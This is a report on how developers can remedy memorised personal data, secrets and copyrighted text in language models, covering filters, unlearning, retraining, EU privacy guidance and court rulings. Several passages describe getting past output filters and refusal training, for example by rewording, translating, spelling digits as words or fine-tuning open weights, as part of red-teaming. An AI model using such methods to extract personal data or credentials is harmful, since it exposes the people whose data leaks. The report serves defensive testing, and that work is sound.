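Goldfish loss is much better suited to book chapters than to phone numbers. About four in five ten-token numbers would have no token left out of the loss, and the model might guess a missing token anyway. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, offers no guarantees and suggests leaving out more tokens when the data is sensitive. If one token in four were left out, only about 6% of ten-token numbers would remain complete, but the model would also learn less from each document.

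The developers tested the base models for memorised book passages, which is the right test for an open-weight release. With greedy decoding, the models tended to repeat themselves, and repetitive output would score low for copying even if the model had memorised the passage. The developers therefore also sampled at random. This output was almost as varied as real prose and still showed no more copying than expected by chance, which makes their favourable result for long passages more convincing.

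The swiss-ai team currently provides no output filter for Apertus, according to its download page for version 1.5, *Apertus v1.5 8B*. It handles requests to delete personal data by updating the filters on its training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year. It strongly advises users to download the new weights every six months, but cannot make them do so. People can still download the first version's base model from swiss-ai's page *Apertus 70B 2509*, along with copies saved at intermediate stages of training. That page recorded 528 downloads in a month.

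Even users who switch to version 1.5 get a model built from the weights of version 1.0 rather than retrained from scratch. The team trained the 8-billion-weight model on 4 trillion more tokens and the 70-billion-weight model on 2 trillion more. If version 1.0 had memorised somebody's address, the extra training might make the address harder to extract but would not reliably remove it.

Apertus already has many users who would each need to update their own copy. CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents in-house, that a Basel news outlet runs it locally, and that researchers have built medical models on it. The team has also released 16 compact models made by distillation and compression. CSCS also offers Apertus 1.5 as an online service, where it can replace the model or add a filter for every user at once.

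### What happens after a withdrawal

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, contained links to child sexual abuse images. He had identified 1,008 links to known or likely abuse images among the 5.8 billion captioned image links that made up the dataset. LAION, the German non-profit that published the dataset, withdrew it immediately and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it.

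In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a new version of its dataset without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. It also removed links reported by Human Rights Watch to images that might contain private information about children. People with old copies could compare the two versions and delete any links missing from the new one. LAION's content filters had removed tens of millions of other links, so the comparison does not reveal which links led to suspected abuse images. But LAION still had to urge laboratories using the old dataset to switch.

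Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Thiel called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Eight months after Thiel's report, the company Runway ML had just removed an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

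Other people then put copies on the same site. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes its copy as a mirror of the withdrawn original, and *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes its copy as an archival re-upload. The main concern with this model was that people could use it to make new abuse images, so the case is weak evidence about memorisation. But it shows that a model can remain available after a company takes down its own page.

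Removing the model from hosting platforms still has some value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. For memorised data, removal should therefore do more to reduce accidental disclosure than to stop someone looking for a particular record.

### What to do before publishing weights

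Before releasing model weights, a developer should test each model without the filters that protect its hosted service. It should audit both the base model and the chat model, even if it plans to release only the chat model, because the instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 405B hid most of the memorised book text without removing it. It should also compress the chat model, train it further on harmless text and sample from it repeatedly, since people who download it may do the same.

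Before releasing the model, the developer can still clean the data and retrain if the audit finds sensitive data. Research on dangerous knowledge also favours this approach. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering pretraining data produces safeguards that resist tampering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that filtering may prevent misuse more robustly. But both deal with whole topics, and to remove one patient's diagnosis, the developer has to find every page that reveals it.

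Withholding the base model is a weaker precaution. It keeps outsiders from using the version that reproduces memorised text most readily, but the chat model may contain the same text, and further training can make it reproduce that text. Withholding the base model also makes the developer's claims harder to check. Liu and colleagues could show how tuning had changed Llama 3.1 405B only because Meta had published both versions.

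A staged release gives the developer more chances to find a leak. The developer could first offer the model as a hosted service, while it can still correct mistakes for everyone. It can't learn from this stage what happens when people change the weights, so it could next give the weights to a small group of testers under contract. It should publish them only after fixing what the testers find.

### The case for letting outsiders look

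Open weights and open data make leaks much easier to find and measure. An outsider with the weights can calculate the probability of a memorised string directly, compress the model or train it further. If they also have the training data, they can tell whether the model has copied a phone number or made one up. Researchers can do little of this with a closed model unless its developer cooperates, which is why so many measurements of memorisation come from Pythia, OLMo and Llama. *Open Technical Problems* gives a similar example from safety research, where the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

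LAION argues that Thiel could inspect the links in its dataset because it had published them, whereas a private dataset could contain similar links without outsiders knowing.

Openness helps much less with repairing leaks than with finding them, because copies of the model that people have already downloaded can't be recalled. Publishing the training data can also disclose private information without anyone having to extract it from a model. This may add little to the risk if, for example, a phone number is still on a public web page, but if its owner has had the page taken down, the dataset and the model may both keep the number available.

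Giving selected auditors the weights and data under contract would provide many of the same benefits before publication, but the developer would choose the auditors. LAION did not commission Thiel's investigation, and says it learned of the findings from a journalist the day before the report came out.

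## Which remedies do regulators and courts accept?

European privacy regulators accept output filters for memorised personal data when retraining would be disproportionate. Copyright law is less settled. A Munich court has held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights are an infringing copy, so filtering the model's output cannot remedy the infringement. A London court held that another model's weights were not an infringing copy. Both cases have gone to appeal. No US court has decided this question, but the Federal Trade Commission has made several companies delete whole models trained on data they should not have used.

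### When privacy law applies to a model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people and often gives them a right to have it erased. It doesn't cover anonymous information, so a developer whose model counts as anonymous has no duty to erase anything from it.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models store no personal data, because their weights hold only relationships between fragments of words. On that view, people can object to what a model outputs but cannot demand a change to its weights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, rejected any such general answer in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Regulators have to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

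- somebody extracts personal data about the people in the training data from the model;
- a user obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider every means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract memorised data from the model, given the cost, time and technology available. They also look at how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, whether it used protections such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks.

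The EDPB requires the likelihood of extracting personal data from a model to be "insignificant", but gives no number. An audit that finds no personal data using ordinary questions is not enough, because an attacker may choose better prompts. The form of release also matters, since the public can attack a published model in more ways than employees can attack an internal one. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and many people do, so a developer would struggle to argue that further training is not a "reasonably likely" means of extraction. If further training could make a model output personal data, as it did with the books in Llama 3.1 405B, the model should fail the EDPB's test.

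The French regulator, CNIL (2025), takes the Opinion to mean that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorise it. It suggests that developers put robust filters around a model to prevent the processing of personal data. A filter may therefore affect both what a system leaks and whether the law covers its use. CNIL and partners including France's cybersecurity agency are also developing a software library to test whether a model processes personal data.

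### Retraining first, filters second

CNIL has given the most practical advice on what to do when the GDPR applies. The preferred remedy in its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) is to delete the person's data from the training set and retrain the model. CNIL says developers should consider this whenever it would not disproportionately restrict their rights, particularly their freedom to run a business. Whether the restriction is disproportionate depends mainly on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its disclosure would do.

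The results of this test vary widely between models. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on discharge letters can repeat the fine-tuning without one patient's letters for a few dollars, and it would find it hard to justify not doing so because the letters are highly sensitive. The developer of a 70-billion-weight model would have to spend about $13 million to remove one office phone number that is still on a public website. Most disputes will fall between these cases, and CNIL does not set a cost above which retraining becomes disproportionate.

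To limit the cost, a developer may retrain periodically and handle many requests at once. But the GDPR normally allows one month to respond to a request, and two more if the requests are complex or numerous. If CNIL expects the new model within that time, retraining a large model every three months is too slow. Even if each run took only two months, a new run would have to start every month to meet every request within three months. At $13 million a run, that would cost $156 million a year.

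CNIL's final version of this guidance, from 2025, allows a developer to filter the model's outputs where retraining would be disproportionate. The developer must show that the filter works and is hard to get round. CNIL prefers a general rule against outputting personal data over a list of people who have complained. One reason for this preference is that users can discover the names on a list by trial and error, as they did with several names that ChatGPT blocked. A general rule also protects people who don't know that a model has memorised their data, though it will miss some data and block some harmless answers.

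CNIL recommends a list of names that people could use to tell a developer not to collect their data from certain websites, ideally before collection begins. It also advises developers to wait a reasonable time between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people can object while their data is still easy to delete.

Someone who asks for erasure may first have to help the developer find the data. CNIL accepts that a developer usually can't tell which weights correspond to a person. It recommends that developers tell people what further information to supply, then query the model with carefully chosen prompts. If the developer finds nothing but can't exclude memorisation, it should tell the person that the model may still have memorised their data.

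After retraining, the developer has to give users the new version and, if necessary, forbid them by contract to keep using an old one. A company with a few business customers can enforce such a contract, but the developers of an open-weight model such as Apertus can only advise people to update.

### The proposed rule for sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids anyone to process data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. This is a problem for developers who train on web pages, because people discuss their illnesses and beliefs online. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects a mixed set of data as a block, the ban applies if even one item is sensitive. A strict reading of that ruling could make most training on web data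 unlawful.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 9(5) would set its conditions, in three steps:

1. The developer takes measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing sensitive data.
2. If it nevertheless finds such data in its datasets or in the model, it removes the data.
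3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it effectively protects the data, without undue delay, from use in outputs and from disclosure to others.

For example, a developer might discover that its model reveals a named person's HIV status, which the model learned from an old forum post. Under the proposal, the developer would have to delete the post from the dataset because doing so is easy. Removing the information from the model could require a new training run. If that is disproportionate, the developer could leave the information in the weights and use refusal training or a filter to stop the model from revealing it. The proposal would thus amend the GDPR to allow suppression in place of removal when removal is disproportionate.

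The Commission argues that a small amount of sensitive data can remain in a model even when the developer neither wants nor needs it, and that a complete ban would hold back AI development in Europe. A developer also can't remove health data from a corpus without first running software to find it, which is itself processing. The exception would make this cleaning clearly lawful.

Under the proposal, the duty to remove data begins only when the developer finds some, so a developer that never audits its model would have no duty to remove anything. It might then struggle, though, to show that it had taken proper measures at the start. The exception for "disproportionate effort" also favours the largest developers, because larger models cost more to retrain, which gives them a stronger excuse for not doing it. CNIL treats sensitivity as a main reason to retrain, whereas the proposal would let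 a developer keep the most sensitive data behind a filter because the model was expensive. A court could still insist on retraining in a serious case, since "disproportionate" implies a comparison with the harm. The protection must also be effective, and it is hard to see what would qualify for public weights, because anyone can remove the filter.

The privacy group noyb has campaigned against the package's AI provisions. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor were less critical in a joint opinion of February 2026. They accepted the aim of an exception for sensitive data present only incidentally, but wanted a clearer scope and safeguards throughout a model's life. Article 9(5) is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, may change it and must agree on a text before it becomes law.

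### Munich: memorised lyrics are a copy

In copyright law, the central question is whether memorised text in the weights counts as a reproduction of the work. If it does, a developer can infringe by making or copying the model, even if nobody sees the text.

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German writers. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour and granted an injunction, damages and disclosure of information. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the judges compared ChatGPT's answers with the lyrics, found the matches too long and complex to be a coincidence, and concluded that the models contained the lyrics. The court held that storing them only as probabilities in the weights still counted as reproduction, because EU law covers reproduction "by any means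 and in any form".

OpenAI relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. The court held that this exception covers the copies needed to assemble a training dataset, but not a work that ends up in the model. It also held that OpenAI, rather than the users who requested the outputs, was responsible for them, because it had chosen the training data and trained the model.

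In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the court interpreted "reproduction" too broadly. Wyczik reads the ruling as making the mere possibility of reconstructing a work from the weights enough to infringe, which would defeat the purpose of the data-mining exception. The concern about the exception has some force, because developers can't reliably prevent all memorisation, and a right to train that ends whenever a model memorises something offers them little security. The objection about "reproduction" is weaker, because the court relied on outputs that closely matched the lyrics, not on a mere possibility. The technical evidence supports its inference that those outputs came from the weights.

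The same court went further in 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported on 31 July that Suno would have to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges found infringement in the training, the memorisation, the outputs and the offering of the model to the public. They compared memorisation in the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly.

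Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data, according to Conventus Law. That may be true, but it is a poor defence, because 1% of a training set of ten million songs would be 100,000 songs, and GEMA's case concerned six. Suno also argued that GEMA had produced the resemblance itself by entering the full lyrics in 338 prompts. GEMA replied that its prompts contained nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm, so the lyrics could not explain why the music matched.

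### London: the weights are not a copy

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London rejected a similar claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. The judge held that a model which doesn't store or reproduce the pictures can't be an infringing copy of them, even if the developer used them to train it.

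The Munich and London courts disagree about how to describe a model, but their decisions may conflict less than they appear to. The Munich judges saw lyrics that the model had reproduced nearly word for word. The London judge considered a different kind of model and different evidence, and found that the model stored none of Getty's works. A British court might well decide differently if it saw a language model reproduce most of a novel.

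Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending in Germany. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in the week of the hearing.

### Memorised text and retrieved text

Chatbots can also reproduce text that they never memorised. Many search the web when a user asks a question, add the pages they find to the prompt and base the answer on them. Unlearning or retraining would not stop the model from repeating an article found this way, because the text is in the prompt. The developer has to change the search, filter the answer or limit how much the model may quote.

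This distinction seems to have mattered in the first Indian decision on training a language model with copyrighted material. Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court ruled in 2026 on a suit by the news agency ANI against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the ruling a narrow escape for OpenAI. If a court attributes an output to retrieval, it is no longer evidence of a copy in the weights, but the developer may still be liable for showing it.

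In the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over Gemini's use of its news articles. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Szpunar discussed training anyway but described some of those views as provisional. On retrieval, Szpunar advised that reusing press articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

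An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court. If the judges follow this one, they will leave open the question on which the Munich and London courts disagree. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* draws the practical lesson that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles, which calls for output controls.

### A test based on effort

US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that they will give a different answer for each model and each work. A court will find a copy, they think, only if somebody can extract the work with relatively little effort. (Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in some of these disputes but reports having no clients as of July 2026.)

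Their argument starts from the US Copyright Act, which defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed" in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. A compressed music file qualifies, even if it has lost some detail, because it produces the same sound every time. Microsoft Word does not contain *Hamlet*, although it has every letter needed to write the play, because the user would have to supply the text. Language models fall between these examples, and where they fall depends on the work:

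- **Easy to extract.** Given a short opening, Llama 3.1 70B reproduces nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, and does so every time with a fixed method of choosing tokens. Lemley and Cooper expect a court to call this a copy.
- **Possible with persistence.** Some works appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Here they think that the model probably contains the ingredients of a copy and not the copy itself.
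- **Apparently impossible.** The same researchers tried thousands of times to extract the novel *Sandman Slim* from models known to have trained on it, and got nothing substantial. They see no copy in any legal sense.

The middle group is the difficult one. If a prompt produces a memorised passage once in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 outputs are new text. Nobody would say that the model already contained all of those, so it seems odd to treat the one remaining output differently. But Lemley and Cooper also give the opposing argument that the memorised passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the others has a probability of one in 100 million, which would make the passage far more likely than any other output.

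Whether such a passage is "easy" to extract also depends on the method. Random sampling takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable, may find the passage on the first attempt, and if it does, it will find it every time. A court applying this test would have to decide whether to consider the methods of an ordinary user or a researcher. Extraction methods also keep improving, so a developer could release a model that seems to contain no copy of a book and, two years later, face good evidence that it contains one, even if the weights have not changed.

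If a court found that a model contained a copy of a book, every duplicate of the model would be a new copy of the book, including one that a company downloads to its own server. Lemley and Cooper therefore expect open-weight developers to face greater liability than developers who keep their models private, but see no good policy reason for the difference.

A developer would still have two defences. One is that the copying is *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to count as infringement. US courts consider how visible the copied work is, and have excused films that briefly show a picture in the background. Lemley and Cooper think a court might also excuse a model's copy of a memorised book if the product's safeguards make that copy very hard to reach. No court has considered this argument for a model, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study which found that *de minimis* defences usually fail.

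The other defence is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Two district courts ruled in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use. Another court rejected the defence when Thomson Reuters sued Ross, a former rival in legal research. An appeals court upheld that ruling in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross had used Thomson Reuters' material to build a competing product, so the ruling may not help an author whose book a general chatbot has memorised but does not output.

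### What this means for filters and refusals

A filter's legal value depends on which of these views prevails.

| View | Are memorised works in the weights a copy? | Effect of suppressing the output | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich (*GEMA v OpenAI*) | Yes | Prevents infringing answers, but the copy remains | Under appeal |
| London (*Getty v Stability AI*) | Not if the model stores none of the works | Deals with the outputs, which are the only remaining problem | Before the Court of Appeal |
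| Lemley and Cooper | Only if extraction takes little effort | May make a copy in a hosted model too trivial to count | A prediction about US law |

Under the Munich view, a developer has to remove the lyrics from the model, withdraw the model or buy a licence. Unlearning might satisfy a court if nobody could then get the lyrics out, but a claimant could reopen the matter by compressing the edited model and recovering the lyrics. GEMA proved its case with ChatGPT's own answers, so a filter that suppresses such answers would make the infringement harder to prove, but would not make it lawful.

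Lemley and Cooper's test would make suppression most useful for hosted models, because having to get past a filter adds to the effort of extraction. An open-weight model has no such filter, so a court would probably look at what the weights produce on their own. Refusal training changes the weights and would make a plain request less likely to work. Its legal effect depends on whether a court counts further fine-tuning to undo it as "relatively little effort". Lemley and Cooper point out that such fine-tuning produces different weights from those the public uses.

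### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they do. Signatories promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service and to give copyright owners a contact for complaints.

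The code doesn't prescribe a method, so a filter, refusal training or cleaner training data could each count as a safeguard. But the promise covers models that a signatory supplies to other companies as well as those in its own products. A filter on the signatory's own chatbot doesn't protect a customer who runs the model elsewhere, whereas cleaning the training data works in both cases. For open-source models, signatories must still use technical safeguards, but they only have to warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are forbidden, instead of forbidding them in terms of service.

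OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signing is not a defence to an infringement claim. A developer could keep its promise about outputs and still lose a case in Munich because its model's weights contain memorised works.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also order a company to delete a model altogether. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this in several settlements:

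- In 2021, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after they closed their accounts.
- In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent. It also paid $1.5 million.
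- In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete the photos from its face-recognition system and any models built with them. The FTC had accused the system of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters.

These orders are meant to stop a company from profiting from data that it should not have collected or used. A filter would therefore not be enough, even if it kept the model from ever disclosing the data. None of the three cases involved a language model or memorised text. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on a company that contested it. A developer facing the loss of a large language model would have a stronger reason to go to court.

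Under Opinion 28/2024, a European regulator that finds a model was trained unlawfully can fine the developer, restrict the use of the data or order the developer to erase the data it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate.

Copyright owners can also ask for destruction. *The New York Times* has asked a US court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its work. Lemley and Cooper think a court would have good reasons to refuse, but they warn that the milder alternative of removing only the infringing works may not be technically possible. A destruction order would bind only the parties to the case, so for an open-weight model it would leave most downloaded copies in use.

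## How should a developer choose among the remedies?

A developer who discovers a leak usually needs a quick remedy to stop the disclosure and a slower one to deal with its cause. If only the developer has the weights, the quick remedy is normally an output filter. The choice of slower remedy depends mainly on whether the data entered the model during pretraining or fine-tuning, because repeating a fine-tuning run can cost a few dollars and repeating pretraining can cost millions. If the leaked data is a password or access key, cancelling it works better than any change to the model.

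Microsoft's security guidance, *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, follows the same pattern in three stages: containment in the first hour, broader measures within 24 hours, and a fix at the source over the following days or weeks. It covers AI incidents of every kind, so applying it to memorised data takes some inference.

### The remedies compared

In the table, partial retraining means repeating one stage of training, restarting from an earlier checkpoint or retraining one shard. Costs cover only computing. Deployment times are rough estimates that include testing.

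| Remedy | Coverage | Cost | Time to deploy | Loss of quality | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | Requests that resemble the training examples; needs no list of memorised text | Low | Days to weeks | Usually small, but the model may refuse legitimate requests | Unusual prompts and further training can bring the text out |
| Output filter | Nearly all exact copies of listed text, fewer near-copies, and unlisted data with a recognisable form | Low, plus upkeep | Minutes for a new entry, days for a new detector | None in the model, but the filter blocks some legitimate answers | Rewording gets past it, and anyone with the weights can leave it out |
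| Approximate unlearning | Listed passages, often without their paraphrases | Under $200 for 10 million tokens in a large model | Hours to run, days or weeks to test | From almost none to severe | Compression or further training may restore the text |
| Partial retraining | Everything the deleted data contributed in the repeated part | From under $10 for a small fine-tune to over $1 million for the end of a large run | Hours to weeks | Usually little | Text learned earlier, and copies the search missed |
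| Full retraining | Everything the deleted data contributed | About $13 million for 70 billion weights | Two months or more | Usually little, unless the developer adds differential privacy | Copies the search missed, and old versions still in use |

The quality figures for unlearning are the least dependable. When another team repeated the best method from Sakarvadia and colleagues on the same model, it measured much more damage than the original team had reported. A developer should therefore measure the damage on its own model before relying on a published result.

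The table has no row for red-teaming because it repairs nothing, but developers need it to test every remedy. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends trying to reproduce the original attack and running red-team exercises before a repaired system returns to use. The most useful tests depend on the remedy.

| Remedy | What red-teaming adds |
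|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | Finds wordings that the model doesn't refuse, and shows whether harmless further training brings the text back |
| Output filter | Finds spellings, formats and translations that get through, and counts the legitimate answers that the filter blocks |
| Approximate unlearning | Shows whether the text returns after compression, repeated sampling or further training |
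| Partial retraining | Shows whether the model had already memorised the data at an earlier stage |
| Full retraining | Finds copies that the cleaning missed, and other people's data that has become easier to extract |

### Five questions, in order

The US standards agency NIST notes in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) that staff may choose remedies faster and more easily if they already have criteria for choosing. Five questions can serve as criteria for memorised data. The questions that can save the most work come first, an order inferred from the evidence on each remedy.

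1. Can anyone end the harm outside the model? The owner of a leaked password can cancel it. The leak may also come from somewhere other than the weights. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) warns that people can mistake the results of a web search for something the model has memorised. The developer should turn off search and try the prompt again.

2. Is the data a known list or an open class? One person's phone number is a known item, so the developer can search for it, filter it and test for it. "All private phone numbers" is an open class. Unlearning can't cover a class, because it needs the exact examples. The developer needs refusal training and a filter that recognises phone numbers by their form, and should mask the whole class before the next training run. One reported item is often a sign of others, and NIST warns that teams may underestimate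 an incident if they don't check other likely targets.

3. Who has the weights? If only the developer has them, a filter protects every user. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer must also check their versions. If the weights are public, filters and refusals protect only people who choose to keep them, and the developer can correct only its next release.

4. Must the data be removed, or only not disclosed? This depends on the law and on the complaint. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs may be no answer to someone who objects that a company trained on their data without consent. Someone who objects only to disclosure may be satisfied with suppression. They compare this with a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, under which Google had to hide certain links from people searching in the EU but did not necessarily have to delete the stored data.

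5. At which training stage did the data enter? If it entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat that stage. If it appeared only late in pretraining, a checkpoint saved beforehand can spare most of the cost. If copies are scattered through pretraining, removal means training again almost from the start.

A developer with several leaks also has to decide which to handle first. NIST suggests ranking incidents by factors such as the data affected and how easily the organisation can recover, rather than taking them in order of arrival. Microsoft says severity depends on who is affected and in what setting, as well as on the number of records. One leaked diagnosis may therefore deserve attention before a thousand leaked office numbers.

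### How layers combine

A developer can use refusal training and a filter together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unprotected model would leak private data 100 times a day. If refusals stop 95% of these leaks, five remain. If the filter then catches 90% of those, one leak remains every two days on average:

100 × (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.90) = 0.5

If the filter catches only half of what refusals miss, five times as many leaks remain:

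100 × (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.50) = 2.5

Testing the filter by itself can't show which of these results is right. Suppose the filter catches 90 of the original 100 leaks when testers turn refusals off. The ten it misses could include all five that get past refusals, or none of them, so there could be anywhere from zero to five leaks a day.

Some requests that avoid a refusal will probably also get past the filter. Asking in French for a phone number spelled out in words, for example, may work against both for the same reason. This overlap should be smaller if the two layers check different things. For example, the developer could combine refusals based on the user's request with a filter based on the digits in the output.

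The developer should test the layers together by collecting outputs that leak despite refusal training and counting how many the filter catches. If it catches 36 out of 40, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be from about 76% to 97%. In the illustration, that range would leave between 0.15 and 1.2 leaks a day.

Removing data from the weights instead reduces the number of leaks that reach the other layers. Suppose retraining on cleaned data cuts the original 100 leaks a day to two. Even with the weaker filter, 0.05 a day would remain, or about one every 20 days. If a thief stole the weights and ran the model without refusals or a filter, the same use would produce two leaks a day instead of 100.

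All these figures are averages for ordinary use, and don't apply to an attacker who has found a prompt that gets past every layer.

### A private phone number in a hosted chatbot

Suppose a woman finds that a chatbot gives out her mobile number when someone types her name. Only the developer holds the model's 70 billion weights, and her number came from a few old web pages.

The developer should not expect her to change her number, and should immediately add it to the output filter. Microsoft recommends being able to take at least one containment step within an hour of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause. It regards blocklists as a temporary measure and advises extending protection to related variants within 24 hours. For a phone number, these would include different spacing, digits written as words and answers in other languages.

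The developer should then move from a list to a general rule. If the system isn't meant to produce personal data, CNIL suggests software that recognises personal details in the output and replaces them with placeholders. If the developer has to keep a list, CNIL recommends securing it and checking whether the filter makes it easier to work out who has objected.

For a lasting fix, the developer should delete the number from the training data, mask other private numbers there, and wait for the next scheduled training run. An extra run costing about $13 million would be hard to justify while the filter works. The developer should tell the woman that the filter hides her number but that the model may still contain it until the new version comes out.

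The filter has failed if her phone number appears in any readable form. Testers should sample her original prompt and several rewordings of it about 3,000 times each, which will usually catch a leak as rare as one in 1,000 attempts. After retraining, they should turn the filter off and compare the probability of her number with those of thousands of random numbers with the same area code. If hers still ranks near the top, a copy probably remained in the training data after cleaning.

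### Live credentials in a coding model

A developer can't assume that the owner of a key exposed by a model has already cancelled it. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that code-completion tools have exposed thousands of credentials from their training code, at least two of which still worked. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites research that found many secrets in public code still valid long after programmers had published them. It also reports that the security company GitGuardian counted 23.8 million secrets added to public GitHub code in 2024, though the company's detectors can't show how many worked.

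The developer should get the key cancelled immediately. It can cancel its own key, but for someone else's it should contact the owner or the service that issued it. It should not test the key, because that may itself be unauthorised access, and it does not need proof that anyone has misused the key. After the model-sharing site Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to stored secrets in 2024, it advised affected users to replace their credentials without establishing that the intruder had taken every one.

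If a model has memorised a single key, cancelling the key may be enough. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* similarly advises developers who have published a secret in code to cancel or replace it first, after which rewriting the repository's history may not be worth the trouble. The case for leaving a model's weights alone is stronger, because changing them costs more than rewriting a repository's history and the cancelled key no longer works.

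Unlearning one cancelled key would achieve almost nothing, and the model has probably memorised others. The developer should add a filter for common key formats and search the code in its training data for every credential it can recognise. It should report the credentials that still work and mask all of them before the next training run. Some passwords will remain, because those that people made up have no standard format.

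*Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) shows how a developer could run the failure test. The study tested for accidental disclosure by giving OLMo models coding prompts written without reference to the training data. It imitated an attacker who knows part of the data by masking the secrets in training code and asking the models to complete the code. It then measured how often at least one of several outputs for the same prompt disclosed a secret.

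A developer can run both kinds of prompt with the filter on. The remedy has failed if an output contains a key that its issuer confirms is live. A cancelled key in the output is still a warning, though a weaker one, because the filter would have let through a live key of the same form.

### Patient records in a fine-tuned model

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on discharge letters, and staff notice that the model reproduces parts of them. The letters were not in the base model's training data.

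The hospital should immediately take the fine-tuned model out of use and return to an earlier version that did not train on the letters. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this kind of rollback, but only after saving copies of the weights and the exact outputs, since a model may not produce the same text twice. These copies also contain patient data, so the hospital should encrypt them, restrict access and set a date for deleting them. It should also ask its lawyers whether it must report a breach, because health-privacy and data-protection laws can set deadlines for this.

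The lasting remedy is to remove identifying details from the letters and repeat the fine-tuning from the base model, which costs less than $10 in computing. Unlearning would save almost nothing and give much weaker evidence that the data is gone. The developer can add a filter as well, but it shouldn't replace retraining when retraining is this cheap.

Two of CNIL's examples support treating this case differently from a large general model. In the first, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that gives information about such figures' roles. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would cost so much. In the second, an insurance model trained on real cases reveals details of a man's claim settlement, and its developer must in principle offer a solution. Patient records are at least as sensitive as insurance claims, and this model costs far less to retrain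 than the model in the first example.

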